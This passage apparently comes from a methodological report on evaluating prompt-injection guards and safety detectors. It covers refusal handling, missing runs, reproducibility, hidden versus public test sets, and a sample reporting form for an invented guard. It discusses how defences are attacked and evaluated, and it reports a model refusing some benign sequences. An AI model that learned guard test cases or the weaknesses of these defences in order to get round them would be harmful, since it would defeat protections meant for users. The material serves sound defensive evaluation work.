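The choice can matter more than any difference between models. Mahaboob Ali and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.8 about 482 stand-ins for toxins and 362 benign sequences. It refused to discuss 368 of the stand-ins and 24 of the benign sequences. The first two rows below give the published results, and the third follows from the same counts:

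| Treatment of refusals | Recall | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Leave them out | 28.1% | 1.5% |
| Count them as flags | 83.0% | 8.0% |
| Count them as passes | 6.6% | 1.4% |

All three rows describe the same answers from the same model. Which row fits a deployment depends on what the system does when it receives no verdict. If it blocks the action, a refusal counts as a flag. If it lets the action go ahead, a refusal counts as a pass, and the guard stops almost nothing. The row that leaves refusals out fits neither system, and it is especially misleading here because the model refused hazardous cases far more often than benign ones.

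Counting refusals as flags gives a recall of 83%, but that doesn't show that the model recognised the hazardous sequences. The researchers describe a refusal as a policy response that happens to be correlated with hazard.

Missing runs have a similar effect. In the July test, DeepSeek-v4-flash gave verdicts on 69 of 100 hazardous examples and caught 54. That is 78% of the examples it judged, but 54% of all 100 if the missing ones count as not caught.

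A usage limit can remove runs without making the whole test fail. *From Attack Simulation to SIEM Rule* (2026) tests a tool that attacks a system and writes detection rules from the attacks that get through. The first attempt to repeat the experiment with an LLM reached the provider's daily token limit after the second of five runs, which made the results misleading. The researchers raised the limit and repeated all five runs, which produced 8, 8, 8, 10 and 8 successful attacks.

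Rerunning failed cases is reasonable if the fault has nothing to do with the system under test, but otherwise it can inflate the score. The harness described in *Power Systems Agent Benchmark* (Trashchenkov, 2026) retries a task after a dropped connection or an exhausted quota. It never retries because the agent gave a poor answer or none at all, since that would turn the result into the best of several attempts. The harness records the reason for each retry and reports scores with and without the retries.

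Connection failures can also matter in deployment. If an agent keeps running unprotected when its guard is unavailable, attackers have a reason to overload the guard. The score after retries measures how well the guard judges text, but the score without retries is closer to the protection a user gets.

### Whether published scores held up

Recomputing a score from saved files can reveal an unrecorded setting even when the score is correct. Mahaboob Ali and colleagues recomputed ten confidence intervals from their saved counts, using the default setting of 2,000 random resamples. Nine matched, but the upper end of the tenth was 87.0% instead of 88.4%. With 500 resamples, all ten matched exactly. The original analysis had used 500 without recording it.

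*Blind, Not Weak* reran its whole comparison of five guards twice, with the same attacks and the same 100 harmful behaviours. The criteria for judging whether the findings had held were set beforehand, and the overall interpretation of the results did not change.

Their first analysis of these reruns contained an error. They had corrected the code for two of the eleven attacks in only one of the three runs, so part of the apparent variation between runs came from differences in the code. After they fixed this, the variation became slightly smaller on one target model and one point larger on the other. This is a good reason to store a hash of the harness with every run, since a program could then have detected that the code differed.

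Tests by other teams have produced less favourable results, though these teams usually use different test cases as well. *PIArena* (2026) ran published defences, including PIGuard and Prompt Guard, on a shared set of tasks and attacks. Defences that had looked robust in their original tests did not generalise well. *Adversarial Prompt Evaluation* (2025) retested the SmoothLLM defence and found that it performed poorly on benign datasets, a weakness the original evaluation had not shown.

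These results do not mean that the original scores were wrong, only that the defences did less well on other cases.

Some papers report safety scores without the details needed to rerun the test. *Semantic Overlays* (2026) compares its results on PIArena with those in other papers. One of those papers reports that 1% to 6% of adaptive attacks succeeded against its defence, WARD, but doesn't name the language model it protected. The attack success rate depends on that model, so nobody can repeat the test or compare the figure fairly with others.

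Comparing a detector with published scores is also not the same as rerunning its competitors. *Gate AI* ranks its detector first on eight benchmarks, but takes its competitors' scores from other publications. The developers acknowledge that splits, dataset versions and text preparation all differ. Where they can, they adjust their threshold to match a competitor's false-positive rate, but they do this using the same cases they then score, which slightly favours their detector.

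### Open tests and secret tests

Publishing every test case lets others check the labels and reproduce the score, but it also lets builders train on the cases. Keeping the cases secret prevents that training but leaves readers unable to inspect the test. The 2024 paper that introduced BELLS complained that the most complete benchmarks for prompt injection were proprietary, and argued that safeguards should be evaluated openly so that developers and users can trust the evaluation.

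Trashchenkov's benchmark tries to combine the two by publishing the program that makes the cases and keeping its seeds private. It tests agents on electrical engineering problems, such as setting a protective relay or restoring power after a fault. There are 41 families of task, each with public examples. The operator makes and uses a held-out case as follows:

1. The generator starts from a public case and draws new numbers for it from a private seed. These might be the loads on a network, the weather or the location of a fault.
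2. A reference program solves the new case.
3. The evaluator checks that this solution is valid and that no small change to it would score higher.
4. If the case fails a check, the generator draws again in a fixed way, so the same seed always leads to the same accepted case.
5. The agent receives the case without the answer, in a sandbox from which it can't reach the evaluator.
6. The operator publishes only total scores, because an agent's answer to a single case could reveal its solution.

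Anyone can inspect the generator to see how the cases are made without learning the exact numbers in a particular round. But they can also learn the families of cases, the structure of each problem and how the numbers can vary. Agent developers can run the generator with their own seeds to produce as much practice material as they like.

A guard test built this way would reveal its attack families, templates and synonym banks. This matters more for text than for electrical networks, because a short list of words gives few combinations, so private seeds would not protect the 600-case generator described earlier. A guard could learn the style of even a much larger generator, so the operator would also need to keep some attack families and synonym banks private.

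The operator could make past rounds fully checkable by publishing a hash of the seed before the test and the seed itself after the round ends. Others could then confirm that the seed matches the hash, regenerate the cases and rerun the guards. The seed must be long and random, because if it were a number below one million, anyone could find it within seconds by hashing every possibility.

An independent registry should hold the hash, as with a frozen guard. Mahaboob Ali and colleagues acknowledge that their records lack this independent evidence. Their analysis plans state that they fixed the criteria before seeing the results, but that statement is in the same file as the criteria.

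With a hidden test set, a third party keeps all the cases and runs the guards itself. The industry consortium MLCommons divides the prompts in AILuminate, its safety benchmark for chat models, into practice prompts for developers and official prompts that it keeps hidden. Ursekar and colleagues use software to enforce a similar separation. Their test cases stay on a server that the system under test can't read, and the server scores only the final version that the system submits.

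A hidden set gives builders less to learn from than a public generator does, but readers have to trust the third party's labels. The third party can look for errors by examining the cases that every guard gets wrong. Trashchenkov did this and found an evaluator fault that automatic checks had missed.

The cases also stay hidden only if the guard runs on the third party's own computers, because every test call to the developer's servers sends the developer one of the cases.

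Replacing the test cases regularly limits the damage from any leak, and the organiser can publish each old set after retiring it. However, writing new cases takes work, and one round may be harder than another. The organiser can estimate the difference in difficulty by running the same frozen reference guards on both rounds.

| Arrangement | What outsiders can inspect | What builders can learn in advance |
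|---|---|---|
| Public cases | Everything | Everything |
| Public generator, private seeds | How the generator makes cases | Families, templates and word banks |
| Hidden set run by a third party | Scores and any released examples | The general kinds of attack, and any practice cases |
| Regular replacement | All retired cases | Earlier rounds |

### A reporting form

The form below is for an invented guard called Tollgate, which checks tool outputs for injections. Its recall fell by 15 points on held-out attacks, while a reference guard's fell by 8, so about half of Tollgate's drop may be because the held-out attacks are harder. The interval for the remaining 7 points includes zero, so the test can't establish whether Tollgate overfitted to its development cases.

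| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Guard | Tollgate 2.1, an open-weight language model that gives the probability that a tool output contains an injection |
| Frozen files | Guard code, prompt, weights and threshold: SHA-256 7c1e…a904. Harness and scoring program: SHA-256 e25b…13f8. Both published on 1 September 2026, with full hashes in the manifest |
| Software and settings | Package versions in the lockfile; one named GPU model; temperature zero; ordinary batching; prompt caching on |
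| Seeds | Development: 0 to 1,999. Held-out: one private 128-bit seed, from which the generator computes a seed for each case. Hash published on 1 September; seed due for release on 1 December |
| Families | 30 in development and 30 others in the held-out set |
| Templates and banks | 90 templates and 12 synonym banks in each set, with no shared entries |
| Duplicates removed | Development: 200 of 2,000 generated cases. Held-out: 312 of 2,112, of which 187 were exact copies and 125 near copies |
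| Cases | 600 attacks and 1,200 benign outputs in each set; half of the benign outputs are hard benign cases |
| Threshold | 0.62, chosen to flag 1% of benign development cases |
| Recall | Development: 576 of 600 (96.0%). Held-out: 486 of 600 (81.0%) |
| False positives | Development: 12 of 1,200 (1.0%). Held-out: 30 of 1,200 (2.5%) |
| Generalisation delta | 15 points in recall; 95% interval 6 to 24 points, from resampling whole families |
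| Reference guard | A hosted LLM judge whose prompt predates both sets; version and dates in the manifest. Recall 84.0% in development and 76.0% held-out; false positives 2.0% and 2.5% |
| Adjusted delta | 7 points; 95% interval −3 to 17 points |
| Looks at the held-out set | One version scored, with no changes afterwards |
| Repeat runs | Two further runs on the held-out set caught 485 and 487 attacks |
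| Failures | The agent blocks any output that the guard has not judged within five seconds. This happened with 6 held-out attacks and 3 benign outputs, counted above as flags. Counted as passes, they give a recall of 80.0% and a false-positive rate of 2.25% |
| Missing runs | None. A rate limit stopped 14 calls to the reference guard, and the harness repeated them |
| Cost | 7,200 guard runs in two GPU-hours and 3,600 reference calls, about $15 in total |
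| Recompute from saved responses | `./rerun.sh --manifest release-3.json --replay` |
| Run the guard again | `./rerun.sh --manifest release-3.json --live`, available for the held-out set once the seed is public |
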